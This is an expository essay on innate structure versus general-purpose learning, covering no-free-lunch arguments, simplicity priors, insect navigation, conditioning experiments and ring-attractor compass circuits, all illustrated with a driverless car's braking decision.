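# Built-in structure versus general-purpose learning in safety-critical AI

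## What is built in and what is learned

Built-in structure is any part, constraint or division of labour that designers fix before training starts. General-purpose learning uses one mechanism for many kinds of problem and makes only weak assumptions about each. Nearly every working system has some of both. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, describes a spectrum. At one end is IBM's chess program Deep Blue, whose programmers wrote its knowledge in by hand. At the other is a densely connected neural network (a program of many simple numerical units, in which training adjusts the strengths of the connections), which gets nearly all of its behaviour from data. Humans and other animals fall in between.

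Chollet thinks two common views of the mind are both probably wrong. One, which he traces back to Aristotle and Locke, is that the mind is a blank slate that can turn any experience into knowledge. The other, from evolutionary psychology, is that it is a collection of special-purpose adaptations. AI research has favored each in turn. Early researchers tried to write human knowledge down as rules, but the blank-slate view has gained ground since machine learning revived in the 1980s.

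This leaves the questions of whether any learning is general-purpose and whether built-in structure makes a machine more reliable in the behaviour on which safety depends. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel answers no to the first, largely on the evidence of animals such as ants and bees. Answering the first question doesn't settle the second. Even if Gallistel is right, one large network could brake more reliably than a system designed by engineers, because evolution fitted the ant's circuits to the ant's problems over millions of years, whereas engineers may fit a car's parts to the road badly. If he is wrong, and one mechanism can learn anything from enough examples, a hand-written rule that applies the brakes could still save lives in situations for which there were few examples.

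### A car at a crossing

When a driverless car approaches a pedestrian crossing and a parked van hides part of the pavement, the car must either slow down or carry on.

One way to build a self-driving car is from modules, which are parts with their own jobs and defined interfaces to each other. A perception module turns camera images into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A world model is an internal model that predicts how the environment changes, including after an action, such as where everything will be in two seconds if the car brakes or if it doesn't. A planner compares the possible courses of action and selects one. The alternative is an end-to-end learner, a single network trained as a whole to turn sensor input, such as camera images, into actions, such as steering and braking. Engineers don't give it predefined categories such as "van". These designs overlap in practice,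 since engineers can train each module on data, and an end-to-end learner may develop something like a world model inside itself.

Suppose the training recordings show human drivers slowing down every time a van stood beside a crossing, and every van was white. The rules "slow down near parked vans" and "slow down near large white objects" both fit the recordings. A learner's prior, also called its inductive bias, is whatever makes it favour one rule over another when both fit its data equally well.

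The choice does no harm until the car meets a brown van. This is a case of distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in use and those met in training. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of when learning from data works, rules out such differences by assuming that the training cases and all later cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The theory's guarantees therefore don't apply when the car drives somewhere new.

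Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or do other serious damage. Average performance is a poor guide to how safe such a system is. Suppose two braking systems are each tested at 100,000 crossings. System A brakes too sharply at 1,000 of them but never hits anyone. System B makes only one error, but that error is failing to brake for a child. B's error rate is 0.001% and A's is 1%, but A is safer. Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If a system fails at an average rate of one in 100,000 crossings, a test of 100,000 crossings has about a 37% chance of finding no failures. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 100,000, a tester needs roughly 300,000 crossings without a failure, and the test crossings must resemble the ones the car will meet later.

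### Why every learner has a prior

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the usual definition of bias in 1980, which Gordon and Desjardins quote in their survey as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from strict consistency with the examples. A learner with no such basis can memorise its examples but can't generalise to new ones.

A small version of the crossing shows why. Suppose the car must learn a rule for when to slow down from three yes/no facts: whether a person is at the crossing, whether the light is red, and whether a parked van blocks the view. These facts make 8 possible cases, and each can be labeled "slow" or "don't slow", so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules. The training drives cover six cases, in which the human drivers slowed whenever at least one of the three facts held. The two missing cases have both a person and a red light, one with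 a van and one without. These two cases can be labeled in four ways, so four rules fit everything the car has seen. The table shows how many unseen cases each guess gets right under each of the four rules. The case without a van comes first in every pair.

| Learner's guess | True labels: slow, slow | slow, go | go, slow | go, go | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow, slow | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
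| slow, go | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| go, slow | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| go, go | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Averaged over the remaining rules, every learner gets one of the two unseen cases right, the same as flipping a coin. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general count in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs already seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ rules remain, and each label is correct at any given unseen input in exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them. Here, 4 rules remain, and "slow" is correct in 2 of them at each unseen case.

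This is a simple form of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert made famous. Practitioners often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, in which they hold back some data and keep the method that does best on it. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that keeping the method that does worst on the held-back data is just as good when averaged over all possible problems.

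Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies when the prior itself is learned from earlier problems or inherited from evolution, because earlier problems are only more data. They imagine a population of creatures, each wired from birth to compute some function. Each day, a single input kills every creature that gives the wrong output. If the first generation is a uniform sample of all possible functions, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on day four. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that real evolution had a better start because molecules form simple computing devices more often than complicated ones. An animal's innate structure, like a car's software, therefore depends on a prior.

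The table counts all mistakes equally, but at a crossing some mistakes are worse than others. Wolpert noted in a related working paper that under some other ways of scoring errors, such as squared error, some learners still perform better than others without any assumptions about the world. Suppose the penalty is 1 for slowing down needlessly and 100 for failing to slow when necessary. Over the same four rules, a car that slows in both unseen cases has an average penalty of 1, and a car that carries on in both has an average penalty of 100. The cautious car has learned nothing about those cases, so its advantage comes entirely from the penalties. A designer can set these without any theory of learning, which is another reason to keep the question about safety separate.

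### Why the theorem does not make learning domain-specific

Every learner needs a prior, but it doesn't follow that every domain needs its own. The theorem averages over all possible rules with equal weight, while in the real world some rules are more likely than others.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make this reply in detail in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs the data. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so almost all strings are incompressible. At most about one in a thousand can be shortened by eleven bits or more, whatever their length. A uniform average over problems is therefore an average over noise, where there is nothing to learn. Real datasets compress well, so a learner that favours short descriptions can do well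 in many domains. In the crossing example, it would pick "slow if any of the three holds" over "slow if any of the three holds, unless a person and a red light come together", and would be right on both unseen cases if traffic follows the shorter rule.

Goldblum and colleagues found evidence that actual networks have this tendency. They took tables of data on topics such as airline delays and clicks on adverts, and turned each row into an image with one pixel per column. They fed the images to convolutional networks, which are designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Neither assumption holds for a table, yet the networks predicted well. A mathematical limit on their errors, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, was close to the measured errors. Untrained language models with random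 weights also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews similar findings for rules on yes/no inputs, like those in the crossing example, though the tendency breaks down for some unusual network settings.

A broad prior can work well in many domains and still do worse than a narrower one in some of them. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for better activation functions (the formula by which each unit turns its input into an output), because these partly determine how simple a network's solutions are. For image classification, the search found functions close to the standard ones, so the usual preference for simplicity was near-optimal there. On several other tasks, functions that favoured more complex solutions did better.

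A deeper objection is that a rule's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. A language with a single word for the rule with the odd exception would make that rule the shorter one. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection. Classical theory has theorems that connect a small class of candidate rules to good generalisation, whatever the rules in it look like. They know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single rule, so they consider a preference for simple rules a substantive assumption about the problem. Ebtekar and colleagues grant that any prior can pass for a simplicity preference in a suitable code. They respond by measuring length relative to everything the learner already has access to. A rival can then beat their ideal predictor only by as much as the rival's own code already contains about the data, up to a constant. The ideal predictor cannot be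 computed, so it is a standard to compare real systems with rather than a design for one.

None of this shows that learning must be domain-specific, a claim Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves reject. A single general procedure is to pick the rule that best fits the data from a class of limited flexibility. With enough data, this will probably come close to the best rule in any such class. Choosing a class that contains a good rule, however, depends on knowledge of the domain. The learning procedure can therefore be general even when its starting assumptions are specific to the domain, a possibility that slogans on both sides tend to leave out.

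Goldblum and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about which priors to use. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, argues that they are valuable when problems are not uniformly distributed because, given the theorems, people have to admit that they are assuming a match between problem and method. He says nobody has yet formalised the assumption that makes cross-validation work. For driving, the match matters most in rare cases. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* mentions the worry that networks may favour simplicity too much and miss subtler features of the data, but sets it aside as a second-order effect. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain average accuracy, but a driving system that misses such features could fail to detect a child behind a van at a crossing.

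### Where structure can sit

Designers can build structure into a learning system through its architecture, training objective, training data or the fixed code around the network. These four categories are adapted from *Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to combine prior knowledge with data.

The architecture determines which rules the network can represent. A designer might split a car's driving system into perception, world model and planner, or make the network treat a pedestrian on the left of the image the same as one on the right. According to *Informed Learning by Wide Neural Networks* (2022), the set of candidate rules should contain the best one and preferably be small. Because a restriction may exclude the best rule, Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends a flexible set of candidates with a soft preference for simple ones.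 Enough data can overrule that preference. Researchers disagree about how much a hard restriction still helps when data are plentiful.

The training objective is the score that training tries to improve. Adding a penalty for passing close to pedestrians makes the network more likely to leave them a wide margin, but only in the situations that come up during training. The penalty doesn't guarantee how the network will behave in a situation that training didn't include, such as meeting a brown van in the snow.

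Training data also carry structure, because people decide what goes into them. Engineers can add simulated scenes in which a child runs out from behind a van, or use traffic rules to label recordings that nobody has labelled by hand. This changes the data the network learns from but leaves the network itself as general as before. Whether it counts as building something in is partly a matter of taste.

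Fixed code around the network acts after training. *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge* (2021) describes using existing knowledge to check and post-process a model's output. In the car, this could be a few lines of code that apply the brakes whenever the measured distance to an obstacle falls below the stopping distance, whatever the network recommends. This rule works the same way on a street unlike any in the training data, but it depends on the sensors measuring the distance correctly and won't apply the brakes if they miss the child.

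## The case from ants and bees that all learning is specialised

Engineers choose where to put structure in a machine, whereas natural selection shaped the structure in animals. Gallistel (2000), in *The Replacement of General-Purpose Learning Models with Adaptively Specialized Learning Modules*, argues that selection produced a separate mechanism for every kind of learning problem, and compares these mechanisms to sense organs. An eye cannot hear, and no biologist looks for a general-purpose organ that solves "the problem of sensing". Yet most theories of learning assume a general-purpose process that solves the problem of learning.

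He argues against associative theory, which holds that experience strengthens or weakens connections between ideas, or between neurons, whatever the ideas are about. Its most widespread modern form, in his view, is the artificial neural network. He claims instead that whenever an animal learns, it uses a mechanism as specific to that learning problem as the eye is to light. This is a strong claim, since a single general-purpose learner anywhere in nature would refute it.

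### How an ant finds its way home

Gallistel's first example is *Cataglyphis bicolor*, an ant that forages on the hot, bare ground of the Tunisian desert. The ant twists and turns until it finds a dead insect. Then it runs more or less straight back to its nest, a hole about 1 mm wide that may be 50 m away. It leaves no scent trail. It relies on path integration, keeping track of its position by summing its own movements. Sailors call this dead reckoning.

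The computation has two inputs, heading and speed. For each short interval, it multiplies the animal's speed by the time to get a distance, splits this distance into an east-west part and a north-south part, and adds each part to a running total. If v is the speed, Δt the interval and θ the heading in degrees clockwise from north, the east total grows by v·Δt·sin θ and the north total by v·Δt·cos θ. An ant's nervous system may use different coordinates, but it must do something equivalent.

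Suppose an ant walks at 0.5 m per second and makes four straight legs.

| Heading | Time | Distance | East total | North total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 80 s | 40 m | 40 m | 0 m |
| North | 60 s | 30 m | 40 m | 30 m |
| West | 20 s | 10 m | 30 m | 30 m |
| North | 20 s | 10 m | 30 m | 40 m |

The ant has walked 90 m and is now 30 m east and 40 m north of its nest. Reversing the two totals gives the home vector, 30 m west and 40 m south. Its length is √(30² + 40²) = 50 m, and it points about 37 degrees west of south. The ant can forget the separate legs, because the two totals are enough to work out the way home.

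A heading error of only 2 degrees, however, leaves the ant about 1.7 m from the nest after a 50 m run (50 × sin 2°). The nest hole is only a millimetre wide, so the ant needs some way of searching for it when the run ends.

Wehner and Srinivasan (1981), whose experiment Gallistel describes, picked up ants just as they turned for home and carried them more than half a kilometre to unfamiliar ground, where a marked grid let the experimenters trace each ant's course. The ants ran within a degree or two of the compass direction from the capture point to the nest. They went slightly farther than the right distance, then stopped abruptly and began a systematic search for the nest. Familiar landmarks could not have guided them. In an earlier experiment, Wehner and Flatt caught ants as they came out of the nest and moved them to a spot nearby. Those ants had made no outward journey from which to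 work out the way home, and they wandered in circles and took a long time to get back or never did.

Gallistel (2017) points out in *Learning and Representation* that the running total must also not shrink over time in memory. Otherwise, an ant that sat still would behave as though it were getting closer to home.

### Bees that had seen only the afternoon sun

Path integration also needs a compass. Ants and bees use the sun, which is so far away that its direction barely changes as the animal travels, unlike that of a nearby bush. But the sun moves across the sky. Gallistel notes in *The Principle of Adaptive Specialization as It Applies to Learning and Memory* that its compass direction can change by more than 40 degrees in an hour. An ant that treated the sun as fixed for that hour would set off 40 degrees wrong and end a 50 m run about 34 m from its nest. To avoid this, the animal must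 know the sun's direction at each time of day. Because that direction also depends on latitude and season, genes alone are unlikely to supply this knowledge.

Dyer and Dickinson (1994) investigated how honeybees learn the sun's daily course. They raised bees in an incubator and let them forage only in the last four hours of daylight. During those hours the sun stays roughly in the west and covers less than a fifth of the angle it sweeps between dawn and dusk. In the version Gallistel describes most fully, the bees flew to a feeder due west of the hive. A returning bee dances on the comb, and the angle between the dance's central run and the vertical matches the angle between the food and the sun. On those afternoons the bees ran straight up, which signalled that the food was in the direction of the sun.

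The experimenters then waited for a day of heavy cloud and let the bees out in the morning for the first time. Because the experimenters knew where the feeder was, they could work out from each dance where the bee took the sun to be. For most of the morning the bees ran straight down, which meant they were placing the sun in the east, where they had never seen it. Shortly before noon the dances scattered in different directions, and within an hour all the bees had switched to placing the sun in the west.

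The bees did not dance as if the sun moved gradually through the south, as the real sun does. They would have done so if they measured the sun's average speed and extrapolated, as researchers had thought. Gallistel concludes that bees inherit a function that relates the sun's direction to the time of day. The function always places the sun somewhere in the east in the morning and somewhere in the west in the afternoon, and experience adjusts its settings to fit the local sky. This is a clear example of an innate prior, because countless schedules for the sun's movement fit four hours of afternoon sun, and the bees all favoured the same kind.

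### The argument as premises

Gallistel's argument from these cases runs roughly as follows.

1. Learning is the acquisition of knowledge from experience.
2. Different kinds of knowledge require different computations.
3. Natural selection fits biological mechanisms to particular problems, as it fitted the eye to light and the lung to gas exchange.
4. In well-understood cases, such as path integration and the sun's schedule, the learning mechanism is specialised.
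5. Therefore all learning mechanisms are specialised, and there is no reason to expect a general-purpose one.

Different kinds of knowledge almost certainly require different computations. Nobody could learn the grammar of a language by summing displacements, for example. But it doesn't follow that each computation needs its own evolved mechanism, since one computer can run both a payroll program and a chess program. Gallistel needs to show that brains don't acquire their programs in some comparable way. The bee evidence supports him, because the bees' limited experience could not have taught them that the sun is in the east in the morning. He also cites young birds, which hear the songs of many species but have an innate template that picks out the kind of song to copy.

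His other main example is language, where he compares the bee's function to a universal grammar, an innate set of principles whose settings a child works out from what people say. He admits that by no means all linguists accept this theory, so it is weak evidence that all learning is specialised.

### Does path integration count as learning?

Gallistel discusses why many people find it perverse to call path integration learning. Some object that it is an innate mechanism with only one function. He replies that this is like refusing to count the eye as a typical sense organ because it only sees. The objection assumes that a general-purpose learner exists, which is the point in dispute. Others object that the ant needs only one outward journey and doesn't get better at running home with practice. He replies that repetition belongs in the definition of learning only if learning is the gradual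 strengthening of something, as associative theory assumes. In *Time to rethink the neural mechanisms of learning and memory*, Gallistel and Balsam (2013) likewise argue that much learning is rapid and does not depend on events occurring close together in time.

These replies are fair, but they show less than Gallistel wants. If learning is acquiring knowledge from experience, an ant does learn where it is, but so does a car that counts the turns of its wheels, and engineers would call that tracking a position. The ant updates two numbers by a rule that stays the same throughout the journey. The car at the crossing had to find the rule for when to slow down from examples that fitted several rules. The debate about priors concerns problems where the rule has to be found, so path integration has little bearing on it, whether or not we call it learning. The bees are better evidence, because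 a bee has to settle on one schedule for the sun out of the many that fit what it has seen.

### From some cases to every case

Navigation is an old problem that almost every moving animal has to solve, so we would most expect to find specialised mechanisms there. Conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event predicts another, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a sound meant food, is a harder test of the claim that all learning is specialised. Psychologists designed conditioning experiments to reveal the general laws of learning. Gallistel argues that even these experiments reveal a specialised mechanism, one that works out from a stream of events what predicts what, and when.

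Gallistel cites experiments in which pigeons pecked for food that became available at fixed intervals of 30, 300 or 3,000 seconds. They began pecking at about the same fraction of the interval in each case, which suggests that they remembered how long it was. If each unrewarded trial weakened a connection, adding nine of them for every rewarded trial should increase the number of rewards an animal needs in order to learn. In other experiments he cites, the number hardly changed. Animals can also learn that a shock comes only when a tone is absent, although the tone and the shock never occur together.

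Gallistel and John Gibbon proposed a model in which the animal estimates the rate of reward or shock that each stimulus contributes, assuming that the rates add up. Suppose a rat spends 100 minutes in a chamber and receives 10 shocks. A tone sounds for 20 of those minutes, and 2 of the shocks occur while it is on. The tone has coincided with two shocks, so a simple pairing rule would link them. The model instead solves two equations, in which c is the rate due to the chamber and t the extra rate due to the tone:

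- 10/100 = c + (20/100)t, for the whole session
- 2/20 = c + t, for the minutes with the tone

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.8t = 0, so t is zero and c is 0.1 shocks per minute. The tone makes no difference, so the model predicts that the rat won't come to fear it. Robert Rescorla's experiments in the 1960s had shown that background shocks affect conditioning in this way.

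The timing results are a serious problem for the associative models that Gallistel criticises, but they are weaker evidence that no learning is general-purpose. A mechanism that learns predictive relationships between events can handle food, shocks, tones and lights, and perhaps anything else that happens in sequence. The recordings a driverless car learns from are also streams of events whose statistics change. If a mechanism with such a wide range counts as specialised, the thesis comes close to saying that every learner has some structure, and the no-free-lunch theorem already establishes something like that without evidence from animals.

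Animals also show a narrower kind of specialisation, in that they learn some associations more easily than others. Garcia and Koelling (1966) gave rats water that either tasted of saccharine or came with a flash and a noise, then gave them an electric shock or made them ill. Rats that had been ill avoided the sweet water but not the noisy water, and rats that had been shocked did the reverse. In *Biological Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1994 report from Lund University, Balkenius takes this as evidence that there is nothing general about learning. But a rat with a single learning rule could also produce this result if some of its connections were stronger than others from birth. In that case only the prior would be specialised, not the learning procedure.

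### The dispute over a geometric module

Psychologists have tested one proposed module especially closely. In Ken Cheng's 1986 experiments, disoriented rats looked for food in a rectangular box. They often confused the correct corner with the one diagonally opposite, even though features in the box told them apart. The mistake makes sense if the rats were using only the shape of the box. In both corners a rat facing outwards has, for example, the long wall on its left and the short wall on its right. Cheng proposed that rats find their bearings with a geometric module that uses the shape of their surroundings and ignores colours, smells and objects. Gallistel defended a similar view in his 1990 book *The Organization of Learning*.

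If geometry has a separate module, landmarks should not interfere with learning about shape. *Shape Shifting* describes an experiment that fits this prediction. Rats learned to find food in a rectangular arena with a different landmark in each corner, so the landmarks alone were enough to locate it. When researchers removed the landmarks, the rats still searched the correct corner and its diagonal opposite more than the other two, so they had learned the shape even though they didn't need it. Experiments with pigeons and people have given similar results.

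Other experiments have found interference. Blocking occurs when an animal that already has one reliable cue learns less about a second cue that arrives later. Associative theory predicts this because the cues compete for the same reward. *Blocking Spatial Navigation Across Environments That Have a Different Shape* (Buckley, Smith and Haselgrove, 2015) reports experiments in which people who had learned to use a non-geometric cue learned less about the local geometry, and vice versa.

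A defender of the module can reply that many studies used coloured walls as landmarks, and that a coloured wall might count as part of the boundary, in which case the competition would take place inside the module. *Learned predictiveness training modulates biases towards using boundary or landmark cues* reports competition between the geometry of the walls and separate objects inside the arena, which is much harder to explain this way.

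There are now several theories of why the rats make these mistakes, and *The hippocampus is not a geometric module* describes three that do not assume a dedicated module. Miller and Shettleworth treat geometry as one more cue that competes for associative strength, and show how landmarks can sometimes strengthen learning about geometry. Newcombe and her colleagues think that animals weight each cue by how reliable and noticeable it has been. Stürzl and colleagues suggest that an animal simply remembers the view from the rewarded place and moves to make its current view more like it. Cheng himself, in a 2013 review with Huttenlocher and Newcombe, found that each theory fits a good part of the data but none explains all of it.

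Associative theory has its own difficulties with space. Tolman and Honzik (1930) let rats explore a maze for days without reward. Once food appeared in the goal box, the rats quickly did as well as others that had found food there all along, so they had already learned the layout without reward. *Interactions of spatial strategies producing generalization gradient and blocking* describes two opposing views of spatial learning. The view that animals build a map from all the available cues, whether or not they are rewarded, has trouble explaining blocking. Theories based on rewarded associations can't easily explain how animals learn a place quickly and without reward.

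These objections don't undermine the evidence for path integration, because the displaced ants had no familiar shapes or views to use. But the rat experiments show how risky it is to infer a module from behaviour. Cheng's original results seemed to come from a dedicated geometric system, and decades later it is still unclear whether one exists.

### Could specialised modules share a learning rule?

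Ants that forage among bushes or grass also learn routes by sight. Modellers attribute this to associative learning in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the insect brain that also link smells with rewards. In one kind of model, each view along the route activates a small set of cells, and a reinforcing signal weakens the connections from those cells to an output cell. Familiar views then produce a weak output, and the ant stays on its route by turning towards the view that produces the weakest output. Path integration could supply the reinforcing signal when the ant is on course for home. If these models are right, the ant's brain combines a specialised position tracker with a learning circuit that serves both sight and smell.

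Whether a mechanism has its own circuit is therefore a separate question from whether it has its own learning rule. Jeffery (2010) writes in *Theoretical accounts of spatial learning* that theorists have traditionally assumed that the same learning processes apply everywhere, partly because this is the simplest assumption. Spatial learning challenges this assumption because it seems to follow different rules from other kinds of learning. But circuits with different inputs and wiring can behave differently even if their connections all change in the same way, so different behaviour doesn't prove that the learning rule is different.

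Gallistel concedes part of this. In his chapter on adaptive specialisation, he observes that the same kind of electrical impulse carries sound along the auditory nerve and images along the optic nerve, and that DNA stores instructions for very different structures in a single code. He thinks the mechanism of memory may be universal for the same reason. Gallistel and Louis Matzel (2013), in *The Neuroscience of Learning*, add that specialised computations can all use the same primitive operations. But they reject the usual candidate for a shared rule, long-term potentiation, which is a lasting increase in the strength of a connection after the neurons on both sides have been active. They argue that an animal relearns a lost association faster than it first learned it, whereas potentiation is no easier to produce the second time.

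Endress (2019), in *Duplications and domain-generality*, proposes a possibility between specialised and general-purpose learning. Evolution often copies a gene or a structure and then modifies the copy. Old World monkeys and apes, for example, acquired three-colour vision after the gene for one light-sensitive protein was duplicated. Endress suggests that mental mechanisms can multiply in a similar way. People notice that the last syllable repeats in "dubaba", and animals as different as ducklings and bees can also detect that two things are the same, by sight or smell. Endress suspects that these abilities come from many local copies of one simple circuit rather than a single general-purpose detector, because even within language people can detect repetition among some kinds of items and not others. Such an ability could be called general at the level of the computation and specialised at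 the level of the circuits.

If Endress is right, Gallistel's analogy with sense organs is partly misleading. An eye can't do an ear's job, but a copy of a circuit used for vision might do the same job for hearing.

### Is there a general learner besides the modules?

Gallistel asks why anyone would expect a general learning mechanism in addition to the specialised ones. He thinks it would be like an organ for all the problems that the heart, liver and kidneys don't handle. Experiments on the mammalian cortex, the brain's outer layer, give one reason to expect a general mechanism. In 2000, Sharma and colleagues reported that they had rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. Cells there came to respond to edges much as cells in normal visual cortex do, and the ferrets could use the region to see.

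The AI researcher Jacob Cannell emphasises this result in his 2015 essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*. His universal learning hypothesis holds that the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms. He also cites blind people who navigate by the echoes of their own clicks and process those echoes largely in cortex that normally handles vision.

The rewired cortex did not work quite as well as normal visual cortex. Cannell suggests crude surgery might be to blame, but auditory cortex may also have some innate fit to sound, and the comparison he reports can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the ferret result counts against the claim that each learning mechanism suits only its own problem, since tissue that normally learns to process sound learned to process visual input. It doesn't show that the tissue had no prior. Sight and hearing both involve finding local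 patterns in a stream of signals, and a cortex that was good at this could serve both senses and still be very poor at path integration.

Cannell also argues from the size of the genome. Genes can specify each connection in a brain of a thousand neurons, but a human brain has about 100 trillion connections, so most of the detail must come from somewhere else. He admits that the argument is hard to quantify. It also doesn't rule out innate knowledge that takes little information to encode, such as "east in the morning, west in the afternoon", which was enough to change what the bees did on a cloudy day.

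Cannell's hypothesis allows for more innate structure than its name suggests. He accepts that the learning and reward machinery, the rough initial architecture and a small library of simple circuits are all innate. A path integrator might fit in that library. He says his view differs from its rival mainly in how much of the mind's specialised information it attributes to the genome and how much to experience. If so, the experimental findings on ants and ferrets can both hold, and the balance may differ between species and between skills.

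Reading is a useful human case because writing is too recent for natural selection to have produced an organ for it. Endress describes a region on the left side of the brain that responds specifically to written words. It may have suited reading because it already analysed visual shapes or because of its connections to other regions. Gallistel's supporters can therefore say that reading borrows a specialised mechanism, but reading is still a problem that mechanism did not evolve to solve, and a strictly specialised one should not be able to solve it.

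The biological evidence therefore supports the conclusion that some animals have innate mechanisms that suit one problem extremely well. This is weaker than Gallistel's conclusion, because no experiment with ants or bees shows that every learner must be specialised in this way.

### What the Lund report recommended for AI

Balkenius drew lessons for engineers from the same kind of evidence. He reviewed decades of experiments. In one, rats that had learned to swim through a maze could still find the goal when the experimenter drained the maze and they had to run, so they had evidently learned more than a series of swimming movements. Other experiments showed animals approaching a landmark, finding a place from several landmarks at once, or simply turning right. Balkenius concluded that animals have many interacting ways of learning, and that any attempt to build artificial intelligence on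 one or a few simple principles was "bound to fail".

Later results count against that prediction. Cannell noted in 2015 that neural networks trained by simple, general methods led the field in image recognition, speech recognition and several language tasks. These networks still had some built-in structure, because their designers chose the architecture and the data, but they showed that one learning procedure could achieve much more than Balkenius expected.

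He warned against both believing that a few principles explain everything and combining every available model. Models of perception were usually incompatible with models of reasoning and planning, and the resulting hybrid systems were inelegant and suited only to particular applications. He wanted many mechanisms within a single framework, in a complete system with its own sensors and means of acting.

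The most useful point for safety in his report comes from the psychologist Robert Bolles. A rat can't learn to avoid predators by trial and error, because the first error may kill it, so it needs defences that work from the start. The same reasoning favours giving a car a built-in braking rule, so that it doesn't have to learn to brake from collisions. But innate defences can also block a better response. A frightened rat in a laboratory box often freezes, even when pressing a lever would prevent the shock.

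## Brain circuits for position and direction before experience

Recording from single neurons in a moving animal lets neuroscientists study the mechanisms of navigation more directly than behavioural experiments do. Spatial cells are neurons whose firing tracks place, direction or distance.

*The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* (Wills, Muessig and Cacucci, 2014) describes the main types of cell that represent position and direction in rats. A place cell fires when the rat is in one spot. A head-direction cell fires when the rat's head points in one direction, wherever the rat is. A grid cell fires at many spots in a hexagonal pattern, like the corners of equilateral triangles tiling the floor. Border cells respond to walls. Place cells are in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, and many grid cells are in the medial entorhinal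 cortex next to it.

According to the original theory of the hippocampus as a map of space, the map doesn't depend on experience, because an animal needs it to organise its first experiences of space. To test this, researchers need to know what kind of circuit could serve as such a map and how early in life it works.

### How a ring of neurons holds a direction

To keep track of its heading, an animal needs neural activity that persists when it stops turning and changes when it turns again. The usual model is a ring attractor, a recurrent circuit (one whose neurons feed back on each other) whose activity settles into one of a set of stable patterns. Each pattern represents one heading.

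Head-direction cells can be pictured in a ring, ordered by the directions they prefer. Cells with similar preferences excite each other and cells with very different preferences inhibit each other, so a few neighbouring cells stay active while the rest are silenced. The position of this single bump of activity on the ring represents the heading. Two more groups of cells move the bump, one during left turns and the other during right turns. They receive input from the ring and send output back to cells slightly further round. Faster turns make them more active, so the bump moves faster.

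Noorman, Hulse and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables*, put this into one equation:

τ · dhⱼ/dt = −hⱼ + (1/N) Σₖ [B + E·cos(θⱼ − θₖ) + v·sin(θⱼ − θₖ)] · φ(hₖ) + c

Here hⱼ is the activity of neuron j, θⱼ is the direction it prefers, N is the number of neurons and τ sets how quickly they respond. The function φ converts activity into firing, and is zero when h is negative and equal to h otherwise. B is negative and sets the broad inhibition, E sets the strength of the local excitation, v is the turning speed and c is a constant input to every neuron. Each neuron's activity fades unless input from the other neurons and the constant input replace what it loses.

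A ring of six neurons 60 degrees apart shows how the bump stays in place. With E = 4, B = −1 and c = 1, the connection strength is 3 from a neuron to itself, 1 between neighbours, −3 between neurons 120 degrees apart and −5 between opposite neurons. In this example, the animal faces 0° and isn't turning.

| Preferred direction | Firing | Input received |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 3 | (3×3 + 1×1.5 + 1×1.5)/6 + 1 = 3 |
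| 60° and 300° | 1.5 | (1×3 + 3×1.5 − 3×1.5)/6 + 1 = 1.5 |
| 120° and 240° | 0 | (−3×3 + 1×1.5 − 5×1.5)/6 + 1 = −1.5 |
| 180° | 0 | (−5×3 − 3×1.5 − 3×1.5)/6 + 1 = −3 |

Each active neuron receives exactly as much as it loses, so its firing level stays constant. When the animal turns, the sine term adds about 0.65v to the input of the 60° neuron and subtracts the same amount from that of the 300° neuron, which pushes the bump towards 60°. If the animal stops a third of the way there, the bump can stay where it is, because firing levels of 3, 2.37 and 0.63 in the 0°, 60° and 300° neurons also balance. These levels represent a heading of about 18°.

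This works only if the excitation has the right strength. Noorman and colleagues proved that a ring of N neurons has N − 3 suitable values of E, which for six neurons are 12, 4 and 2.4. At other values, such as 3 or 6, the bump drifts towards one of a few headings when the animal stops, and very slow turns fail to move it properly. Small rings are also sensitive to noise and slight tuning errors.

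### The compass in a fly's brain

Theorists proposed ring attractors for head-direction cells in the 1990s, but as of 2024 nobody had been able to measure the connections between these cells in a mammal. The best evidence comes from the fruit fly, whose "compass" neurons are arranged in a physical ring. Noorman and colleagues held flies by the head, let them walk in the dark on a ball floating on air, and measured the neurons' activity with a microscope. A bump of activity moved round the ring as the fly turned. When the fly stopped, the bump sometimes stayed in place for several seconds, and it showed no sign of drifting towards favoured headings.

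The wiring also fits the model. The fly has two groups of "shift" neurons that respond to both heading and turning speed, receive input from the compass neurons and send output back to them. The ring has far fewer distinct units than theorists had thought necessary for such accuracy. Some flies did much better than others, perhaps partly because walking on a ball is unnatural, so the results show what the circuit can do at its best. Other insects, including bees, probably have similarly small rings, so a small ring doesn't seem to prevent good navigation.

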